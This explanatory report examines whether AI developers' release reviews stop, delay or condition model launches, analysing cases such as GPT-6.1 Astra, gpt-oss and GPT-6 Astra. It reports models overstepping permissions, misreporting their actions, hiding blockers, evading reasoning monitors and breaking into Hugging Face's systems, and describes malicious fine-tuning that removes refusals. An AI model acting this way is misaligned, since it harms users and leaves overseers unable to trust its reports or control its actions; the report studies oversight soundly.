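# Evidence that AI launch reviews block, delay or condition releases

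## How AI developers decide on a release, and what counts as stopping one

Companies that build the most capable AI models conduct a release review of each major model before they make it available to customers, so each company judges a model it wants to sell. Its staff test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, whether it behaves as intended, and whether its safeguards hold up under attack. A committee or a named officer, called the review body, then weighs the results and either recommends what to do or makes the decision.

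Anthropic published the first written safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, and began by asking what each one commits the company to do. For releases, that depends on who has the power to block one and whether anyone outside the company can tell when they have used it.

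### From finished training to general release

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from November 2026, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, engineers train and test the model inside sandboxes, which are computing environments with little or no access to other systems. Internal deployment begins when the company's own employees and systems start to use the model. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, had to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, before internal deployment could begin (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

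Companies sometimes pause internal use of a model for reasons that have little to do with a launch. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI said it had paused employees' access to a long-running model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests and closer monitoring. Such a pause need not change a release date.

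Before an external release, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. Reviewers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which company policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

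A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the threshold and that the new safeguards were good enough for release.

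Astra then had both a general release and a limited one. The general release offered the public a version with strict safeguards. In the limited release, only a small group of testers could at first use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. Developers can combine the two, so one model may count as both released and held back.

A developer can go further and release open weights, meaning it publishes the model's parameters, which OpenAI did not do with Astra. Anyone can then download and alter the parameters, and the developer can neither monitor what people do with their copies nor recall them. The developer also can no longer enforce safeguards that depend on its own servers, such as monitoring that halts a suspicious task. OpenAI therefore lists the release of weights among the changes that call for a new review if they make earlier reports on the model no longer reasonably applicable.

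The public learns about the review mainly from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report tests, risks and safeguards. System cards normally come out at launch, so a model that never launches normally has none. The sign-off record is better evidence. It is the internal file showing who approved a release, when, on what evidence and with what conditions or dissent. OpenAI commits to documenting its reviewers' decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI also promises a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

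### Who advises and who decides

OpenAI's review body is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from several parts of the company. Besides the Capabilities Report, it reads a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which protections cover each route to that harm, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment or ask for more testing of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it recommends different conditions of release or stronger protections. Outright refusal is not a listed option. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risk. An objection from the group would therefore probably lead to a condition or a delay much more often than to a cancelled model.

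The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes every final decision, including whether to deploy and which remaining risks to accept. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, so the members cannot "filibuster" (the framework's term).

One level up, OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. In a statement for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's power more strongly, writing that it can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which sits under the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and oversees safety practices across all of OpenAI. The advocacy group Not For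 Private Gain (2026) points to a further protection, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. The new corporation's directors must consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, which on paper rules out considering revenue.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also does not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce them. Somebody still has to judge what is acceptable, so the stop is less automatic than it looks. For that judgment, the document refers to the decision rules in the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive makes the final decision below the board.

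These arrangements were being revised in late 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it would extend its approach beyond the existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as under way. OpenAI still judged Astra under the existing framework in September. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

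Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, together decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Internal experts first draft a Risk Report, which covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the report and their criticism then go to the chief executive and the officer. The officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, so the role is more than advisory, but the policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

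Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision after it is made. The Trust's members elect part of the board, and the company has tried to insulate them from any financial interest in it. The board and the Trust can each veto a release only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger already posed by other companies' systems, because both must then approve the Risk Report. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the Trust also gained the right in April 2026 to request an outside review of a report and to approve the choice of reviewer, though the reviewer cannot hold a model back.

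These reports are only loosely tied to individual launches. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a model released between reports gets its own published risk analysis only if the company considers it significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft each described how they decide on releases in their February 2025 frameworks, which they may have revised since. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that had reached one of the framework's thresholds could go to general release only if an internal governance body found its written safety case adequate, which gave that body a veto over at least those models. At Microsoft, staff made a recommendation and the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision.

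In all four companies, formal power is an imperfect guide to who stops launches in practice. An adviser can stop a launch if the chief executive always follows their advice, and a board that never asks questions will not stop one even if its charter allows it to.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy publicly promised that the company would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February, no longer contained this commitment.

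Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The company argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a careful developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a second justification. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

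Williams and Freund answer that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk while defending the release would attract as much attention. They add that if collective action is the real obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation, and that it could also have promised to get board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. Their overall verdict is still mildly favourable, because they prefer candour about constraints to a promise the company would not keep.

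How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the pledge had been. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, and they point to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version extended it to cases in which a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The main text of an earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* was also flexible. If Anthropic could not put its required safeguards in place at once, it committed to reducing the risk to acceptable levels until it could. However, many people had understood the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

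The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay in some circumstances. It must do so if it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Such a model is roughly one that could take over the work of Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic must also delay if all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and it has yet to equal them. In other cases, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

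Under the old text, a release without the required safeguards would have broken a published rule unless Anthropic invoked an exception. Under the new text, a launch and a pause can often both comply, so an outside observer has to judge the reasons Anthropic gives in its Risk Report.

### What counts as stopping a release

Approval lets a planned release go ahead. Conditional approval allows it only with stated safeguards or limits, such as the restriction of Astra's advanced cyber abilities to testers or the AI Safety Level 3 protections that Anthropic attaches to some models. A delay moves the release to a later date, which may be unknown. A refusal cancels the planned release. A delay without an end date may turn into a refusal without anyone deciding to refuse.

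A team that expects an objection may withdraw its model, retrain it or reduce its capabilities before submitting it for review. The prospect of review causes such a withdrawal, but it leaves no refusal in the files, and developers don't publish counts of refusals anyway. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, but that was a decision about development and is relevant to releases only if it changed the date of one.

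A review body is a rubber stamp, as the term is used here, if its decisions would be the same whatever evidence it saw. A high approval rate is not enough to show this, because a committee that approves every model may be doing its job well if teams fix faults beforehand, knowing that it would object. A committee that occasionally refuses could still be a rubber stamp if it follows the chief executive's wishes and would have refused whatever the test results. Nobody can rerun a past decision with different evidence, so an outsider has to work from particular cases. Four questions help to test a claim that a review stopped or changed a release.

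1. Was a release planned? A company cannot hold back a research model that it never meant to offer. An announced date, a list of waiting customers or an internal launch schedule would show a plan, provided it is older than the review.

2. Did a review produce a finding? This means a test result or a reasoned judgement that came before the change of plan, and ideally the name of the body that made it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explains what its tests found and why it delayed parts of the model's development and release, but the Safety Advisory Group does not appear in the post. The account is evidence that the company acted on a finding. It is much weaker evidence about the committee.

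3. Did the finding change the plan? The date, the customers or the available abilities should differ from what the developer intended before. Safeguards that it had already scheduled do not count, however prominently the system card features them.

4. Could quality, strategy, publicity or government pressure explain the change as well? The model may have performed poorly or cost too much to run. A better product may have been close to launch. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful the model is, and officials may have asked for restraint in private. These motives can sit alongside a real safety concern, which makes a clean answer rare. Even within safety, causes overlap: OpenAI attributed its slowdown in August 2026 both to the evidence about Astra and to a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company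 that hosts AI models.

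## Models that were withheld

Between 2022 and 2026, Anthropic held back two models, and OpenAI held back one model and one ChatGPT feature. The OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the best evidence that a release review can stop a launch, because it did badly on specific tests shortly before its planned release. In the other three cases, it is harder to tell what the company had planned, what it found or why it held back.

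### Early Claude, 2022

Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude 1 in March 2023.

Anthropic's leaders have explained the decision in different ways. *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME article by Perrigo based partly on interviews with Amodei and nine senior employees, says Amodei worried about what the model might do once it was public and chose to keep testing it internally. It says he also wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, said in 2025 that the company had feared accelerating AI development. According to NDTV, Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath in February 2026 that Anthropic was "worried that it would kick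 off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

These reasons are compatible, but they imply different conditions for release. If Anthropic was waiting for test results, good results should have led to a release. If it feared a race, it lost that reason to wait once another company had started one. Amodei's 2026 account fits the second explanation. He said that Anthropic waited until someone else launched, decided that the arms race had begun and then felt free to release its own model. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023, saying that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. None of these accounts mentions a test that Claude failed in 2022 or passed before its launch.

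Anthropic did not stay behind its competitors for long, despite its fear of a race. Perrigo points out that Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available AI system when the company released it in March 2024. Amodei has called the 2022 situation a "one-time overhang", in which a few companies could see how powerful the models were and the public could not.

There is no sign of a formal review. Perrigo presents the decision as Amodei's own, and neither he nor NDTV mentions a committee or a set procedure. Anthropic had no written safety framework until about a year later. The company may have had an internal procedure that it never described, but on the available evidence the chief executive used his own judgement.

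Accounts differ on whether holding Claude back slowed anyone down. Amodei said in 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months". He was more cautious in 2024, when he told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Perrigo notes that a race began anyway. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the decision, so even if releasing Claude would have set off the same rush of investment, withholding it delayed that rush by at most about three months.

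The gain from withholding Claude may have been smaller. Some observers guess that word of Claude reached OpenAI's staff and encouraged them to launch ChatGPT. Others reply that launching ChatGPT was OpenAI's own choice, and that a rumour among engineers attracts far less money and public attention than a product anyone can use.

Early Claude is weak evidence of review on the four-question test. Anthropic had a model it could have released, but the accounts give no launch date or list of customers, so outsiders can't tell how much the decision changed its plans. Anthropic made a judgement about risk, but there is no known test finding. The answer to the fourth question is more favourable to Anthropic, because it had a commercial interest in launching. Perrigo estimates that waiting probably cost the company billions of dollars, and Amodei thinks it gave up the lead in consumer AI.

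Anthropic's decision not to launch helped its reputation, because many people concerned with AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety above money. It is unclear how much revenue Amodei expected to lose in 2022, before ChatGPT made clear how large the market was. The case is fairly good evidence that one chief executive was willing to forgo a launch, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a review body could have made him do so.

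### ChatGPT's adult mode, March 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for verified adults from December. OpenAI missed that date and shelved the feature in March 2026, but kept ChatGPT available without it.

OpenAI may have dropped the feature because its advisers had warned about it and the system for checking users' ages made errors, which mattered because the plan depended on keeping children out. However, OpenAI's business priorities had also changed, and it may have wanted its engineers to work on something else, which would make it more willing to drop a troublesome feature than a profitable one.

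The case passes the first and third parts of the test, since Altman had announced a date and OpenAI then abandoned the plan. It only partly passes the second. The warnings and errors were findings of a kind, but a warning from advisers is not a release review. The Safety Advisory Group had no obvious role either, because the *Preparedness Framework* does not include sexual content among the severe risks it covers.

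The fourth question is the hardest. Safety concerns or business priorities could each explain the decision alone, or the warnings may have mattered only because the feature had already lost its commercial appeal. Internal records could help distinguish these explanations. Safety would be the better explanation if OpenAI had set a maximum error rate for the age check and stopped work when the system exceeded it, and business priorities would be if managers had moved the staff elsewhere before they saw the error rates.

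### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and gave it to selected organisations, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Attackers could use that skill to break into systems. Anthropic restricted access to give the organisations that maintain those systems time to find and repair the flaws first.

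Commercial motives could also explain why these models were withheld. The most capable models are expensive to run, and a company short of computing power may prefer to serve a few large customers at first. Selective access also creates demand, and calling a model dangerous brings publicity.

The first question is difficult here because Anthropic might never have intended an immediate general release. If it had always planned to begin with a small group, the review did not withhold anything the company had planned to offer the public. On the second question, this case is stronger than that of early Claude, since the stated danger was a particular ability that testers could measure. Only a launch schedule written before the tests could settle whether that finding changed the plan.

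Knowing the conditions for ending the restriction would help answer the fourth question. If safety was the main reason, wider access should follow better safeguards or repairs to vulnerable software. If computing power was the main reason, access should widen as Anthropic obtains more chips, whether or not the safeguards have improved. Safeguards and chip supply may both improve over the same months, so the later release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not by itself show which mattered more.

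### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the GPT-6 Astra model it had released earlier that month. The company had planned to launch the update in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that OpenAI had expected to build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

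Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it did not reliably stay "within scope and authorization" or report properly to users on its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In some tests it began tasks without asking the user's permission and tried to reach outside tools and services when this could be unsafe, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). It also misreported which actions it had and had not taken. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests.

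The two faults are more dangerous together. When a model oversteps its instructions, the user can undo the damage if the model reports it honestly, but may never learn that there is anything to undo if the model misreports what it did.

Jain described a trade-off behind the first fault. OpenAI wants a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. But some obstacles exist for a reason, such as a permission the user has not granted, and a more persistent model is more likely to try to get around them.

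It is unclear who decided to stop the release. Jain explained the decision in public, and Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, says that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns. Neither Beaumont nor CBS News names the person or committee responsible. Under OpenAI's written rules, the final decision would belong to Altman or someone he designated, but the rules do not show whether anyone consulted the Safety Advisory Group or what it recommended.

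In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision but said that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made" and that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold a model that had missed its safety standard, and compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He pointed out that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral decision" but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

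#### Delay or cancellation

The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while the Wall Street Journal called it a cancellation. Both descriptions are defensible. OpenAI cancelled this version, but InfoCity reports that the company planned to use the model as the basis for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series, so customers could still expect a better Astra later.

OpenAI kept releasing other models in the meantime. At its developer conference on 29 September, the day after the announcement, it upgraded its cheaper Sol model to GPT-6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. On 26 October it published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The tests listed there include whether Terra ignores warnings or deceives users, which are close to the faults Jain had described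 in Astra.

OpenAI did not revive GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra than they would have if the planned October launch had gone ahead. OpenAI may have built the new model on the cancelled one, as it had said it intended to do, but the coverage does not confirm this.

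#### Whether the replacement met the same standard

The replacement had a similar weakness. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work, a problem the card covers in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

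OpenAI withheld one model that reported less honestly than GPT-6 Astra and, seven weeks later, released another, GPT-6.2, that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one kind of honest reporting. The release may have been justified, since the fault in GPT-6.2 could be much milder and the model did not show the withheld model's general decline on tests of work done with little supervision. OpenAI also says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. The company may instead have lowered its standard under commercial pressure. Bloomberg notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

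The published comparison doesn't show which of these explanations is correct, because it covers GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 but not GPT-6.1. To check whether OpenAI applied the same standard both times, an outsider would need the cancelled model's scores and the minimum score OpenAI required.

Mowshowitz is also sceptical of the tests. He thought GPT-6 Astra was already badly aligned, so he takes little comfort from a successor with similar scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a review and still misbehave in ordinary use, which makes it harder for reviewers to tell whether a better score means a safer model.

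#### The case for a working review

GPT-6.1 Astra is still the clearest case on the four-question test. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, although the public learned of the date only from reports that the company had dropped it. Tests produced a specific finding before the plan changed, and OpenAI never released the model.

OpenAI is unlikely to have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor general performance, since the model wrote better than its predecessors and handled long tasks with less help. OpenAI had also recently paused training of its most capable models, but this is a weak explanation because InfoCity reports that the pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

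Publicity and politics are harder to rule out as motives. OpenAI announced the decision one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, after months of reports about AI agents breaking out of their limits. Altman had also joined calls for slower development, and cancelling a model made those calls more believable. But OpenAI launched the upgraded Sol the next day, so it was not holding back every new model to appear cautious. It seems to have treated the models differently, as we would expect if its review depended on evidence.

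OpenAI also had a business reason to withhold the model, which is difficult to separate from the safety reason. Customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work, so OpenAI might have withheld the model even if it cared only about sales. Whatever its motive, a review body that stops a model because tests show it to be unreliable is responding to evidence. But the case does not show what the same body would do with a model that was dangerous to others and very attractive to customers.

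### Refusals that stay private

A developer generally has no reason to disclose that it cancelled an unannounced model, and customers who never expected the model won't notice. The public record could therefore understate how often reviews stop releases. The record is also selective, because companies have more reason to publicise a refusal that makes them look responsible than one that reveals an embarrassing failure. Anthropic gained a reputation for caution by withholding an early version of Claude, but there may be less flattering cases that companies have not disclosed.

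Case reports also leave out reviews that found no reason to stop a release. The Wall Street Journal called GPT-6.1 Astra a rare example of a major AI company calling off a release over safety. Such cases could be rare because reviewers seldom object, because teams repair most faults before the review, or because few finished models have a fault serious enough to justify refusal. Case reports alone do not give the total number of reviews, and one refusal in ten would mean something quite different from one in two hundred. The public sees a launch and a system card whether a careful review found no serious problem or the reviewers barely looked.

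## Releases that were postponed

A postponed model is usually released eventually, so outsiders can compare the release with what the developer had planned. The most useful facts are how long the delay lasted and whether the developer changed the model, its safeguards or its list of customers in the meantime. If nothing changed, the developer may have spent the time on tests that found no serious problem, or it may have just been running late, which is common in software projects.

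OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is the strongest case, because the company strengthened its safeguards and restricted some of the model's abilities before release. A year earlier, it had postponed an open-weights model for tests that apparently led to no changes in the model. Anthropic disclosed several delays together in November 2026, but the most publicized one affected the training of a future model.

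### OpenAI's open-weights model, 2025

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI promised to publish the weights of a new language model, which it had not done since GPT-2 in 2019. It then postponed the launch twice. On 10 June, Sam Altman said the model would not arrive that month because OpenAI's researchers had made an unexpected advance and needed a little longer. He gave no safety reason. On 11 July, he said OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, since nobody can take weights back once they are public.

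OpenAI released a larger and a smaller model on 5 August, along with the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The second delay therefore lasted about three weeks, and only that delay provides evidence about safety review.

#### Training the model to be dangerous

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that anyone who has an open model's weights can train away its refusals or train it to be better at something harmful. Checking whether the published version refuses dangerous requests, as developers often do, is therefore not enough. Before release, the team at OpenAI did both kinds of training on the larger model, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

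The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could train an existing model much further but could not build a comparable one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which did not make it worse at answering science questions. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking-competition puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a program to recover hidden text.

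The researchers compared the altered model with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the High threshold. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3.

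In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference and no version of the model outperformed o3. Neither model could complete an attack on a simulated computer network without hints. Most of the failures happened because the model used its time poorly, misused its tools or stopped too early, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field, even after the harmful training. OpenAI also concluded that publishing the weights would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model already came close.

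These conclusions are reasonable, but a model roughly level with o3 may have been only slightly below the biology threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method and noted that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The fourth, ProtocolQA, was therefore especially important in keeping o3 below the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model than they did, since their training data was limited and their tools were simple. But they did not give rival open models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models already were and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They warn against relying only on comparisons with existing open models, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the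 last, could gradually bring open models to a dangerous level.

#### What the outside reviewers could change

METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. Of the six recommendations METR had marked as urgent, it considered five implemented and one partly addressed.

Some of the advice improved the evidence. For example, METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version because the earlier one had overstated their performance. OpenAI also added the protocols with deliberate mistakes to the harmful training after METR asked for material closer to ProtocolQA.

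OpenAI only partly addressed the urgent recommendation to state clearly which results would put a model in the High category. It replied that its judgement was holistic. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning limits it had set before seeing the results, but did not share them. Such limits would be good evidence that the Safety Advisory Group could have reached the opposite conclusion, but while they remain private, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which score would have stopped the release.

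OpenAI also kept the outside review narrow. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights. An earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines had invited proposals for safeguards as well as for tests. METR proposed one safeguard, which it considered low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says these conditions did not alter its conclusions, although it removed a comparison between the draft and published versions of the research paper at OpenAI's request.

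#### Whether the tests changed the release

The tests seem to have confirmed OpenAI's plan. The company never released the harmful versions, and Wallace and colleagues ran their tests on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss whose abilities were similar to the final model's. They report no change to the model as a result of the tests. OpenAI had already filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved some of the remaining biology material. When the researchers compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained on the full amount, they found that the halving, which was meant as a safeguard, had made no substantial difference to its biological ability. OpenAI still released the model.

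It is also unclear how much of the testing the July delay made possible. Wallace and colleagues say they did not run SecureBio's tests on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because it came out after they had finished that part of the analysis. Moonshot released K2 on 11 July, the same day Altman announced the delay. If that explanation is exact, OpenAI had outside results on a harmfully trained version of its model before it postponed the launch. Some work must have continued afterwards, because the paper compares gpt-oss with K2 on OpenAI's own tests.

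The timing also suggests a commercial explanation. A strong competitor had just appeared, and OpenAI may have wanted time to see how its own model compared. Nothing in the published work supports this over the safety explanation, and OpenAI had good reason to be careful with its first open language model in six years. But OpenAI postponed the launch to look for a problem and didn't find one serious enough to stop it. This is weaker evidence of a working review than a delay caused by a bad result, because it doesn't show how OpenAI would have responded to one.

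### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra might have Critical cyber abilities and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter controls. It confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September with its advanced cyber functions restricted.

In the tests OpenAI gathered as evidence in between, Astra scored 100% on a public test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one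 that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a file.

#### Paused training and delayed release

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, but only some of these stoppages could have delayed Astra's release. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to better isolate and monitor its training systems. It then resumed smaller-scale work under tighter controls. The pause could have delayed the launch if the released version of Astra still needed that training, but OpenAI does not say whether it did.

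The company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Those runs were for future versions of Astra, so they cannot have determined when the first version came out. Counting every pause as a delay to the release would greatly overstate how long customers had to wait.

The length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI had not announced an earlier release date for Astra. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release "over the past several weeks", and the release began 27 days after its statement on 7 August. The delay was shorter than 27 days if OpenAI had planned to launch in late August, and longer if it had planned to in July.

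#### New requirements and restricted functions

During the postponement, OpenAI concluded that it had to guard against two dangers, both during development and after release. Criminals could use Astra to attack well-defended systems, and the model could attack such systems without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly as a defense against criminals. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

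To prevent Astra from taking unauthorised actions, the company added monitors that follow its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking exercise, on which it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

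All these figures compare Astra with an older model, so they don't measure how much Astra itself improved between early August and its release. OpenAI says it added the firmer refusals and the monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, but it also attributes Astra's good behaviour to long-running work that began in the earliest stage of training. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the delay. To measure what the delay achieved, an outsider would need results from the same tests on the version of Astra that existed on 7 August.

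The restriction on advanced cyber work is more convincing evidence because it had a commercial cost. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would at first cause more "friction" than it ultimately wanted, and would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. A company that cared only about sales would have little reason to sell a product that mistakenly interrupts paying customers, unless it feared the scandal of another break-in. Concern for safety and fear of scandal are both plausible motives here, and either would make a review more than a formality.

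OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so the company never publicly had a confirmed Critical model with inadequate protection. It could have waited to confirm the designation until it was ready to launch. The statement of 7 August is partial evidence against this, since OpenAI tightened its controls when the designation was still only a possibility. Overall, Astra is good evidence that a finding about danger can change the terms of a major launch, and probably its date.

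### Anthropic's delays, November 2026

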